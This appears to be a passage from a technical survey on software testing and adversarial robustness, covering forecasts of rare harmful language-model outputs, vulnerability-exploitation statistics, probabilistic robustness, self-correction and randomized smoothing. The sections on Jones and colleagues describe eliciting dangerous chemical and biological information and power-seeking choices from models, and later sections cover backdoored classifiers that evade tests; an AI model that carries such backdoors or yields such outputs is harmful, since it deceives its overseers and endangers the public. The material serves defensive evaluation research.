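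The attacker would start with the worst tier, so only the highest estimate matters. A 64-bit input has 65 tiers, counting tier 0. Bringing all 65 estimates down to one in a million takes about 45 million tests, even if every test passes.

The tiers can also be seen as a way to reduce R. Under uniform testing, an attacker who begins with 64 ones makes that input 2⁶⁴ times likelier than the testers did. If the testers divide their tests equally among the 65 tiers, an attacker who draws from any mixture of tiers can't make an input more than 65 times likelier. A million clean tests then limit the attacker's chance of causing a failure to about 0.02% per attempt.

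All this assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the system except its outputs. Mayo and Armstrong acknowledge that background information changes which inputs count as simple. Their example is SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input, such as text typed into a web form. Input that follows the grammar of the database's language is more likely to cause a fault than random characters, which the program will probably ignore.

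Source code is background information too. The bad value in the 64-bit program may have no pattern, but someone with the source file can describe it as "the constant in the comparison". The FFmpeg flaw needs a frame with 65,536 (2¹⁶) slices. To someone who knows the video format, a file that repeats one small slice 2¹⁶ times is simple, so testers who worked upward from simple files might have tried it.

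Every faulty program has a failure with a short description: "the smallest input on which this program fails". But following that description could take 2⁶⁴ steps, and Mayo and Armstrong count only descriptions that produce an input within a time limit. So an attacker who can read the code has to guess only if calculating a failing input from the code would take too long. A password checker that stores a hash meets this condition because its designers chose the hash to make that calculation take too long. Ordinary bugs have no such protection, and language models have made it easier to search code for them.

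### Forecasting a language model's worst responses

A language model's output is partly random, so the model may refuse a request a hundred times and then comply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this randomness to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in testing.

In one study, researchers wanted to predict the worst result in 90,000 queries from a test of only 900. The upper bound on the probability of a failure in N random attempts, 3N/n, is no help here because it comes to 300, and a probability can't exceed 1. But each query has an *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A tester can measure this probability even when it is so small that a single response would almost never show the behavior.

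The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, plotting each against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high. Extending the line predicts the score of the worst query in a larger set.

The line implies that −log p, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst query, shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if p is 10⁻⁸ for the worst of 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for the worst of 1,000, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. The justification comes from extreme value theory, in which the largest values of many random quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assumed one of these, the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with the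 way language models improve with more training.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous information. A model trained to be helpful without safety restrictions wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological topics. The researchers then calculated how likely two Claude models from 2024 and their base models were to give a particular harmful answer to each query.

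| | Jones and colleagues' method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The simpler method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of focusing on the highest ones. Its forecasts are often too low, which is a serious drawback because underestimates give developers a false sense of security.

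When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the sizes they tried, the share was 72%. The other 28% must have included some very large misses. To produce an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, they had to be wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. (Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.)

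A model can word the same harmful information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full responses to each query and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

A model can also be unsafe even if no single query is especially likely to elicit a harmful response. If 100,000 queries each have a 10⁻⁵ probability of eliciting one, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%. Jones and colleagues used samples of 1,000 queries to forecast this combined risk for sets of up to 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

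These forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Unlike most random tests, this one used hostile queries, so it covers attackers who write queries the way the testers did and don't learn from the answers. But real attackers abandon queries that fail and refine those that almost work. The forecasts also don't account for an attacker who simply repeats a query. If the worst query has an elicitation probability of 1%, someone who finds it and sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting the harmful answer.

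Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt and leave that problem to later research. They also point out two weaknesses in deliberately searching for the worst query instead. A tester may search in the wrong place, as the inventors of several image defenses found, or may turn up failures too rare to occur in use. The second weakness matters only for accidents, since an attacker can submit a query that no one would send by chance.

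The method also depends on some sampled queries coming close to causing a failure. A model with a backdoor may have almost no chance of misbehaving on any ordinary query and then misbehave every time it receives the trigger. The ten highest scores in a test without the trigger would contain no sign of the backdoor.

The assumption of a fixed distribution is easier to defend when nobody is attacking. Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 *system prompts*, the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular job. They forecast how likely the worst prompt would make the model to choose a harmful option, such as seeking power, on multiple-choice questions. Their average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But their error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test had made the harmful option the more likely choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

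An attacker could use such forecasts too. Jones and colleagues used theirs to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries generated by a cheap model or fewer generated by an expensive one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the better choice was more than 100 times as effective.

### How likely an attack has to be

Even if an attack would almost certainly succeed, it may be so unlikely that accidents matter more. To compare the two, suppose a system handles U requests a year, fails on a share p of them, and each accidental failure costs c. Let a be the chance of an attack in a given year, s the chance that it succeeds, and d the damage if it does. The expected yearly loss is

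U·p·c + a·s·d.

The two terms are equal when

a = U·p·c / (s·d).

Suppose a system handles a million requests a year and has a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the upper limit after a million clean tests. If each accidental failure costs $1,000, the expected loss from accidents is $3,000 a year. If an attack has a 95% chance of succeeding and a successful one costs $1 million, the expected loss from attacks reaches the same amount when the probability of an attack is about 0.3% a year. Below that probability, most of the expected loss comes from accidents, whose rate random testing can measure.

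As testing and repair make a system more reliable in ordinary use, attackers account for a larger share of the remaining risk, and the break-even point falls. If the developers cut the failure rate to a tenth of what it was, the expected accidental loss falls to $300. An attacker who reads the code and finds one of the remaining bugs still succeeds as often as before, so attacks now account for most of the expected loss if their probability is above 0.03%.

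Random tests can provide p, but a has to come from elsewhere. Records of software vulnerabilities give a rough idea of how selective attackers are. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of the year. That equals 1.4% of the number published in the period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI tools.

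The share of recorded vulnerabilities that were exploited stayed at about 1.4% into November, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). By then, the year's total of recorded vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than twice the figure for all of 2025, and VulnCheck had added 1,363 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. Because the total grew so quickly, there were many more attacks even though the share held steady.

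Google's Threat Intelligence Group counts differently and observed exploitation of only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). That is about a sixth of VulnCheck's share. Its count was also rising, with 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August compared with 127 in all of 2025.

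Both percentages measure whether a vulnerability was seen being exploited by anyone, anywhere, so neither is the value of a for a particular system. The chance that a given company is attacked through one particular vulnerability is lower. But most companies have more than one vulnerability. If a company's software has 50 published vulnerabilities, each with an independent 1.4% chance of exploitation, there is about an even chance that attackers somewhere are exploiting at least one of them.

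The figures also leave out attacks that nobody noticed and flaws that nobody has published. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) reports that about 23% of the exploited vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's data were attacked on or before the day they were published. A defender estimating risk from the list of known vulnerabilities would have missed them.

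Multiplying an average chance of attack by average damage would also be a mistake. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, found that attackers concentrate on a small group of vulnerabilities with severe effects. Suppose that 14 vulnerabilities out of 1,000 would each cause $1 million in damage and the others $1,000 each. The average damage is about $15,000, so if attackers chose 14 at random, the expected damage would be about $210,000. If they chose the worst 14, it would be $14 million.

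Attackers can find such targets quickly, as one recent case illustrates. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the XWEB EVO, a device that controls refrigeration in supermarkets. One lets an attacker take over the device with a single request and no password. Clubic reports that VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded the first attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US vulnerability database. Attackers now exploit two of the 14 flaws, about ten times the average share.

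The chance of attack also depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A system may have had no attacks for years because it controlled nothing valuable, or because no one knew of an easy way in. When either changes, the old value of a is no longer reliable. The median time from publication to first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, and VulnCheck says it has fallen further since the summer.

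### Robustness to most changes

Some researchers want average-case reliability to be the goal for image classifiers as well. *Probabilistic robustness* requires only that a random permitted change to a picture be unlikely to cause an error, whereas ordinary robustness requires that no permitted change cause one.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that most users need to know how probable a failure is. Their example is a network that recognizes objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train one that never makes a mistake, and if someone did, it would probably be too large to prove correct. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. Knowing that a failure exists doesn't help, because that is true of good and bad networks alike. The probability of a failure does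 distinguish them, and most applications have some level of risk that people will accept.

Webb and colleagues also found a way to measure probabilities too small for ordinary sampling. Their method measures how close the network is to an error, for example by the gap between its score for the right class and its highest score for a wrong one. It draws random changes, keeps those that bring the network closest to an error, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the process until the copies cause errors. If each round keeps the closest tenth, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ takes nine rounds, since 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹. Direct sampling would need billions of tests. Like the forecasts for language models, this method works only if some inputs come close to causing a failure without causing one.

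In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues developed a way to train networks for this goal. They choose a tolerance ρ, such as 1%, and count a picture as robust if at most that share of random changes causes an error. They argue that training against the worst case makes a network sacrifice accuracy everywhere to deal with a few rare changes. In a simplified problem with two classes of normally distributed data, they proved that for any fixed tolerance above zero, the loss of accuracy from requiring probabilistic robustness shrinks toward zero as the number of dimensions grows, while the loss from requiring full robustness does not. They also constructed learning problems in which full robustness takes far more training examples than probabilistic robustness.

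On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues' network classified 93.82% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 88.55% of all pictures were robust with a tolerance of 1%. A network trained on adversarial examples by Madry and colleagues' method scored 84.38% and 82.32% on the same measures. Someone concerned only with random disturbances would therefore choose the first network. Under attack, it classified only 0.71% of the pictures correctly, compared with 47.07% for the adversarially trained network.

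The geometry in the section on rare errors explains both the small loss of accuracy and the weak protection. If 1% of random changes to a CIFAR-10 picture cause an error and the boundary is roughly flat, an attacker can cause one with a change 24 times smaller than the random ones. If only one random change in a billion causes an error, the attacker's change can still be about nine times smaller. Keeping the boundary just beyond such a short distance reduces accuracy only slightly, but it barely hinders an attacker who can choose the direction of the change.

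A tolerance of 1% is weak even against an attacker who changes pictures at random. If 1% of random changes cause an error, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of finding one. The tolerance therefore has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of attempts the attacker can make.

Not all supporters of probabilistic robustness claim that it provides security. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposes it for settings without an adversary, where the only inputs that matter are those that real processes are likely to produce. Robey and colleagues compare their approach to smoothed analysis, which studies how algorithms perform when small random changes disturb even the hardest inputs. By the same reasoning, probabilistic robustness can help against an attacker who chooses which object to put in front of a camera but can't control the noise in the resulting picture.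 If the model is probabilistically robust on that picture, the noise will rarely cause an error.

Training against attacks also gives good protection against random changes, but the reverse isn't true. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 networks. The table gives some of its results for one network design on CIFAR-10, with random changes of up to 0.03 in each color value.

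| Training | Unaltered pictures correct | Of those, average share of random changes that leave the answer correct | The two combined | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 0% |
| With adversarial examples | 83.83% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 46.34% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on adversarial examples provides probabilistic robustness "for free", and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for methods that aim at probabilistic robustness alone. But their measure counts only the pictures that a network gets right before they are altered. The combined column includes the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures, and there the network trained with noise is better by almost ten percentage points. A user who faces only small random disturbances would therefore give up considerable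 accuracy for protection against attacks.

They chose this measure deliberately, and they criticize Robey and colleagues' code for including pictures that the network had misclassified from the start, because a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense. Excluding such pictures is a reasonable way to study robustness separately from accuracy, but someone choosing a network needs both.

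The comparison changes when the noise is stronger than in training. With random changes of up to 0.12, the combined figure is about 80% for the network trained on adversarial examples and 66% for the one trained with noise. A buyer who doesn't know how much noise to expect may therefore prefer the network trained on adversarial examples, even if nobody will attack it.

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) derived a lower limit on probabilistic robustness and found that training to raise this limit amounts to a modified form of training on adversarial examples. Their method gives less weight to the examples on which the network does worst, so that a few extreme cases don't dominate, and it improved probabilistic robustness in their experiments. This weighting makes sense if changes to the input come from rain or a dirty lens, but an attacker will look for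 those extreme cases.

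## When a system's structure turns average correctness into a guarantee

Limits on an attacker are hard to verify and may not last. A defender who knows enough about the system's structure doesn't need to rely on them. Some systems can't have isolated failures, so a finite set of tests covers every input. Others let the defender replace the attacker's input with random inputs. Both approaches work even if the attacker has read the code and knows every input on which the original program fails.

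### Covering the input space

If a program has few possible inputs, testers can check them all instead of sampling. This is practical for a 32-bit input but not for a 64-bit one.

For larger spaces, it helps if the output changes slowly. Suppose a controller reads n sensors, each giving a number between 0 and 1, and its output must never exceed 100. The engineers know that changing every reading by up to 0.1 changes the output by at most 5. They test all 5ⁿ combinations of the readings 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Every possible input is within 0.1 of a tested input on every sensor, so if no tested input gives an output above 95, no input can give one above 100.

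Random tests can also establish that no input gives an output above 100. If one did, every input within 0.1 of it on each of the n sensors would give an output above 95. Those inputs fill at least 0.1ⁿ of the space, and they fill exactly that much when the failure is in a corner. So if testers draw 3 × 10ⁿ inputs uniformly and none gives an output above 95, they can rule out an output above 100 with 95% confidence. Because the output changes smoothly, any failure would give outputs above 95 a minimum probability under the test distribution, so a low enough rate of those outputs means that there are no failures.

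| Number of sensors | Grid tests | Random tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 30 |
| 3 | 125 | 3,000 |
| 10 | About 10 million | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | About 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| 3,072 (the color values in a CIFAR-10 picture) | About 10²¹⁴⁷ | 3 × 10³⁰⁷² |

The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the method is practical for input from a few sensors but infeasible for images.

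The engineers also have to know the maximum rate of change, called the *Lipschitz constant*. They can't get it from the tests, because a grid can't reveal a spike between its points. They might get it from the physics of the device or the design of the program, but it is hard to get for neural networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that bounds for a whole network tend to be very loose for expressive networks, and that calculating the exact rate near a single input is intractable in general. If a bound is ten times too high, the grid has to be ten times finer in every direction, which multiplies the number of tests by 10ⁿ. Most ordinary software isn't smooth at all. For example, the output of the 64-bit program from the first section changes completely between one number and the next.

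### Self-correction

Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way to use a program that is right on most inputs to get the right answer on any input. The motivation, according to the lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*, is that complicated, highly optimized code is hard to trust. Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003) explains how the method works.

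The simplest case is a function f that satisfies

f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)

for all x and r. For example, f might multiply a 64-bit number by a fixed constant and keep the last 64 bits of the result, with all additions wrapping around at 2⁶⁴. Suppose that a program P is supposed to compute f but errs on 1% of inputs. To find f(x), the defender does the following:

1. Draw r uniformly at random from all 2⁶⁴ numbers and keep it secret.
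2. Run P on x + r and on r.
3. Calculate P(x + r) − P(r).

If both runs are right, the result is f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x). The number r is uniformly random, and so is x + r, because adding a fixed x only shifts the possible values around the cycle. Each run therefore has a 1% chance of error, and the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2%. This bound holds for every x, even one on which P itself always fails.

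Repeating the procedure with fresh random numbers makes errors much rarer. The majority answer of 11 tries can be wrong only if at least six tries are wrong, and the probability of that is at most

Σ C(11, k) · 0.02ᵏ · 0.98¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of 11. This comes to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. With 21 tries it is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The method works because the attacker chooses x before the defender draws r. Whatever the attacker submits, each input that reaches P has exactly the distribution that the testers used, so the density ratio from the previous section is 1. An attacker who gets a wrong answer by luck can't rely on the same input to produce it again, because the defender draws new random numbers each time. If P fails on only one 64-bit value, an attacker who knows that value and submits it gets a wrong answer with probability at most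 2 × 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 10⁻¹⁹, per try.

The testers only need to show that P errs on less than 1% of uniformly random inputs. About 300 tests without a failure show this with 95% confidence. Without the structure, no practical number of random tests could rule out a single bad value.

The guarantee depends on several conditions. The error rate must be measured on uniform inputs rather than an operational profile, because P will receive uniform inputs. The attacker must be unable to predict r, or they could choose x so that x + r is an input on which P fails. P must also behave as a fixed function. A program that starts to fail after a certain date would pass the tests and later cause the corrector to fail. The few lines of code that draw r, add, subtract and count votes must also be correct.

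Each run's whole input must also be random, not just part of it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) illustrate self-correction with a program for adding and subtracting that is wrong on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, they draw a random u, use the program to calculate x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. If the errors are scattered at random, the three runs have at most a 45% chance of containing an error, so the majority answer over many tries is almost certainly right. If the program were instead wrong on every sum whose first number is 7, its overall error rate could be tiny, but the first of the three runs would fail whenever x was 7, whatever u was.

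Checking P on random inputs normally requires an oracle that supplies the right answers. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's *self-tester* instead mostly compares P's answers with one another. It draws random x₁ and x₂ and checks whether P(x₁) + P(x₂) = P(x₁ + x₂). A program that always returned zero would pass this test, so a second test checks whether P(z + 1) = P(z) + f(1) for random z, which requires only one known value, f(1).

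For multiplication modulo a number, the version that Warmbrand describes needs about 5,000 trials of the first test and 140 of the second for 95% confidence in the result. It passes programs that err on less than 1 input in 864 and fails those that err on more than 1 in 16. A program between these limits may pass or fail, but the corrector works for any error rate up to 1 in 16. The corrector splits each of the two numbers being multiplied into two random parts, so each try takes four runs of the program and is right at least three quarters of the time.

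### Which functions qualify

In general, the function f must be *random self-reducible*, meaning that f(x) is easy to calculate from the values of f at a few other inputs, each random on its own. Warmbrand's examples include integer multiplication, multiplication and exponentiation modulo a number, and matrix and polynomial multiplication over a finite field (a finite number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division).

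*Self-Testing/Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (1991) extended the method to polynomials. The defender draws a random r and runs P on x + r, x + 2r, x + 3r and so on. These inputs lie on a line through x, and along any line a polynomial of degree d is fixed by its values at d + 1 points. For degree 2, the formula is

f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r).

Higher degrees take more runs and require P to be more accurate. According to *Self-Correcting Polynomial Programs* (1996), each try at degree d takes d + 1 runs, and the standard guarantee requires an error rate of at most 1/(4(d + 1)). Degree 2 requires three runs and an error rate of at most about 8%, while degree 1,000 requires 1,001 runs and an error rate of at most about 0.025%.

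For some functions, P can be wrong on most inputs and still be corrected. Gola (2024), in *Matrix Multiplication Reductions*, notes that the standard method corrects a program that gets more than 90% of the entries of a product right. *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* (2022) proves that a program that correctly multiplies only a small share of random pairs of matrices can be turned into one that is right on every pair. Majority voting would fail at such rates, but a proposed product is easy to check by multiplying a random vector by it and by the two original matrices in turn, then comparing the results. Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith (2026), in *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, reduced the computation needed for the correction so that it grows only in proportion to 1/α, where α is the share of pairs that the original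 program gets right. Correcting a program that is right 1% of the time therefore takes about 100 times as much computation as correcting one that is nearly always right, up to a constant factor.

Couteau and colleagues also identify a problem for which nobody can yet correct a program on every input. To solve a system of linear equations Mx = y, a program has to find x from the matrix M and the list y. The defender can easily randomize y by drawing a random z, asking for the solution to Mx = y + Mz, and subtracting z from the answer. Randomizing M in the obvious way requires a matrix multiplication, which would take too long. Couteau and colleagues instead change M in small random steps that preserve the solution, until they reach a matrix on which the program succeeds. This works for every y and for all but a 2^(−n^0.32) fraction of n-by-n matrices.

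That share shrinks faster than any power of n but is not small at ordinary sizes. Taken at face value, the formula gives about 1 in 560 for n = 1,000 and about 10⁻²⁵ for n = 1,000,000. An attacker who can choose M may choose one of the exceptions. Couteau and colleagues consider removing these exceptions the main open problem of their work.

Most software lacks this structure. Nobody knows how to decode one video file by combining the results of decoding random files, or how to recognize a dog in one picture from a classifier's answers on random pictures.

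### Removing backdoors without finding them

Self-correction can also help a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier. A dishonest supplier can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, as explained in the section on unsuccessful searches. Goldwasser and colleagues compare self-correction to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Suppose the true answers are close to a linear function of n quantities, and a company supplies a model that is accurate on most inputs. The buyer wants an answer for an input x*, which an attacker may have chosen. The formula P(x + r) − P(r) no longer works, because the inputs come from a bounded region instead of a cycle. Adding a random r to x* may give a point outside the region, and even if it doesn't, the point's distribution depends on x*, so the attacker can influence it.

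Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two points that lie on a straight line with x*. Each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region, so the model is probably accurate at both. A linear function changes at a constant rate along a line, so the buyer can use the model's answers at the two points to calculate the value at x*. The buyer repeats this and takes the median to remove the effect of occasional bad answers.

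The first point can be drawn at random from the region, but the second has to be drawn from the line through x* and the first using a distribution that puts the right amount of weight near the region's edge. A uniform distribution would put too little there. Suppose the region is an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 centered at x*. A second point drawn uniformly from the line would be within 0.5 of the center half of the time, even though only 2⁻ⁿ of the ball's volume is that close. An attacker could then corrupt the model's answers near the center without noticeably reducing its measured accuracy.

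Because of that requirement, both points are usually near the edge and close to each other, so extending the line back to x* magnifies any error by a factor roughly proportional to n. With 100 quantities, an answer accurate to within 1 unit requires a model accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce the factor from about n to about n^0.9 (from 100 to 63 here, ignoring constants) if the noise in the true answers is random and not malicious. However, the number of questions the buyer has to ask doesn't depend on n, and the basic method needs no correctly labeled examples, while learning a linear function from scratch would take at least a number proportional to n.

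A similar method works for polynomials, and a different one works for certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. These functions are sums of a few simple patterns. The buyer queries the supplied model to find which patterns matter, then uses trusted examples to measure how much each one matters. The new model uses nothing else from the old one, so the backdoor disappears.

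The buyer can test the supplied model's average accuracy with a modest number of random examples, but usually needs other knowledge to justify assuming that the true answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. One of Goldwasser and colleagues' examples is a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. There is no obvious reason why fraud should be close to a linear function of what people write on their returns. Even if the assumption holds, the method guarantees only that the attacker has hardly any influence on the answer. If a few inputs are exceptions to the linear rule, the method will give the wrong answer for them.

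### Randomized smoothing

A defender can give an image classifier a useful structure by changing how it answers, even though image classifiers don't satisfy convenient equations. In *randomized smoothing*, the defender makes many copies of a picture, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and runs an ordinary classifier on all of them. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the ordinary one is most likely to give for a noisy copy. Other researchers proposed the idea and proved weaker guarantees before Cohen and colleagues found the strongest possible one.

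Suppose that the ordinary classifier assigns a noisy copy of a picture to the class "dog" with probability p, which is more than one half. An attacker moves the picture by a distance d. How low can the probability of "dog" go? Noise around the new picture has almost the same distribution as noise around the old one, so the probability can't change much if d is small. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. By Ford and colleagues' formula for a flat boundary, that boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original picture. After the attacker's move, it is σΦ⁻¹(p) − d away, and the probability of "dog" is

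Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This is above one half, and "dog" remains the answer, as long as

d < σΦ⁻¹(p).

For example, if σ is 0.5 and 99% of noisy copies are classified as dogs, no change shorter than 1.16 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. This distance is guaranteed, whereas for an ordinary classifier the same expression only estimates how near the errors are. The proof assumes nothing about the ordinary classifier being smoothed, and knowing only p and σ isn't enough to guarantee a larger radius.

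The defender has to estimate p by sampling. If all n noisy copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. This is the earlier rule for clean test runs, with 6.9/n in place of 3/n because the confidence is higher. For n = 100,000, p is at least 0.99993, and the guaranteed radius is about 3.8σ.

| Noisy copies, all given the same answer | Guaranteed radius at 99.9% confidence |
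|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1 million | 4.3σ |
| 1 billion | 5.7σ |

More sampling therefore increases the radius only slowly, even for a classifier that never changes its answer. A larger σ also increases the radius, but the noise hides more of the picture, so the classifier makes more mistakes.

Sampling gives a worst-case guarantee here because the defender draws the noise after the attacker has chosen the picture. The guarantee is local, so each picture needs its own noisy copies. A defender who receives an altered picture can still use the guarantee, because if the guaranteed radius around that picture is larger than the attacker's change, the original would have received the same answer. An attacker can respond by choosing a change that leaves p barely above one half, so the defender can't guarantee anything and has to decline to answer.

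### What smoothing achieves in practice

The standard measure is *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right with a guaranteed radius of at least a given size. An ordinary network does badly on noisy pictures unless it was trained on them. Newer methods avoid this training by using a separate model to remove the noise from each copy first (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025).

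*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the noise level, σ, vary from picture to picture. One smoothed network chooses σ, and another uses it to classify the picture. The guarantee holds within the smaller of the two networks' radii, because neither σ nor the class can change there. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| Classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
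|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| With noise removal, σ = 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| With noise removal, σ = 1.0 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen for each picture | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The zero in the second row follows from the formula, because the 10,000 noisy copies the researchers used can guarantee a radius of at most 3.2σ, or 1.6 when σ is 0.5. Sun and colleagues improved on the previous best method for adapting σ at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, but a fixed σ of 0.5 still did better than theirs at both. Their method's advantage is that one classifier gives useful guarantees at small and large radii. On the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, their method took about 23 seconds to produce a guarantee for each picture, compared with 14 for ordinary smoothing.

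A radius of 1.0 allows only small changes, such as changing one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per color value allows a move of up to 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, Sun and colleagues' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is under 9%, while leading networks keep about 71% accuracy under the best known attacks with the 8/255 limit. These figures measure different things, because the certified accuracy is a guarantee that also covers many changes the 8/255 limit forbids, while the 71% could fall if someone finds a better attack.

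*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures for a different measure of distance, the sum of all the changes to the color values. At a radius of 3.0 on CIFAR-10, it reports a certified accuracy of 81%, compared with 29% for the best earlier method, in about a tenth of the time. The method replaces plain sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network near each picture. Without a limit on the approximation's error, which Cohen and colleagues did not need, the guarantee applies to the approximation and not necessarily to the network.

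Smoothing protects only against small changes to a picture, not against a rotation or a conspicuous sticker that moves the picture farther than the radius. Within that radius, it guarantees that the answer stays the same, but the answer may still be wrong. When the guarantees are made with 99.9% confidence, up to one in a thousand may be false.

Smoothing also doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a supplier who wants to control the answer for a particular picture can corrupt the classifier's answers for everything around it. The classifier then puts all the noisy copies in the same wrong class, and the smoothed classifier gives that answer a large radius. Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal the corrupted region because it is such a small part of the input space. Their own method resists this attack because it queries the classifier on inputs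 from the whole distribution instead of the neighborhood of one input.

### Building a robust classifier from an accurate one

Smoothing needs a classifier that is accurate on noisy pictures. A method that needed only accuracy on ordinary test data would be more useful. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) examines when that is possible.

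They first show that smoothing can ruin an accurate classifier. Suppose that the inputs are points in a plane. Those in class A fill a disc of radius 1, and those in class B fill another disc some distance away. A classifier answers A inside the first disc and B everywhere else, so it never makes a mistake on real data. With σ above about 0.85, more than half of the noisy copies of any point in the first disc land outside it. The smoothed classifier therefore always answers B and gets half of the data wrong. (Głuch and Urbanke give a threshold of 1.48, which is higher than necessary.)

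One method relies on a gap between the classes. It divides the input space into cells smaller than the gap, so no cell contains data from both classes. To classify an input, it takes a majority vote of the original classifier's answers on real data from the same cell. The vote can be wrong only if the original classifier is wrong on at least half of the data in the cell. If the original classifier's failure rate is μ, the cells with a wrong answer contain at most a fraction 2μ of the data. An attacker can succeed only if the input is in one of those cells or close enough to the edge of its cell for the attacker to move it into another. Placing the cells at random makes it unlikely that any given input is near an edge.

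If the cells are cubes in d dimensions and the gap between the classes is g, an attacker who can move an input by ε succeeds on at most about

2μ + 2εd^1.5/g

of inputs. The second term is the chance that an edge lies within ε, added up over all d directions. This is a worst-case guarantee that depends on an ordinary failure rate, and it holds even if the attacker knows where the cells are.

It is also very weak in high dimensions. In Gilmer and colleagues' task with two spheres, d is 500 and g is 0.3. Keeping the second term below 1% requires an ε of at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, but their trained network had errors at an average distance of 0.18, over a million times farther. The vote also requires data from every cell that matters, and the cube containing the spheres has about 10¹¹⁴⁴ cells. Głuch and Urbanke reduce d^1.5 to d with cells made from balls, and to √d if the attacker doesn't know how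 the space is divided. The number of cells remains a problem, as it was for the controller's grid.

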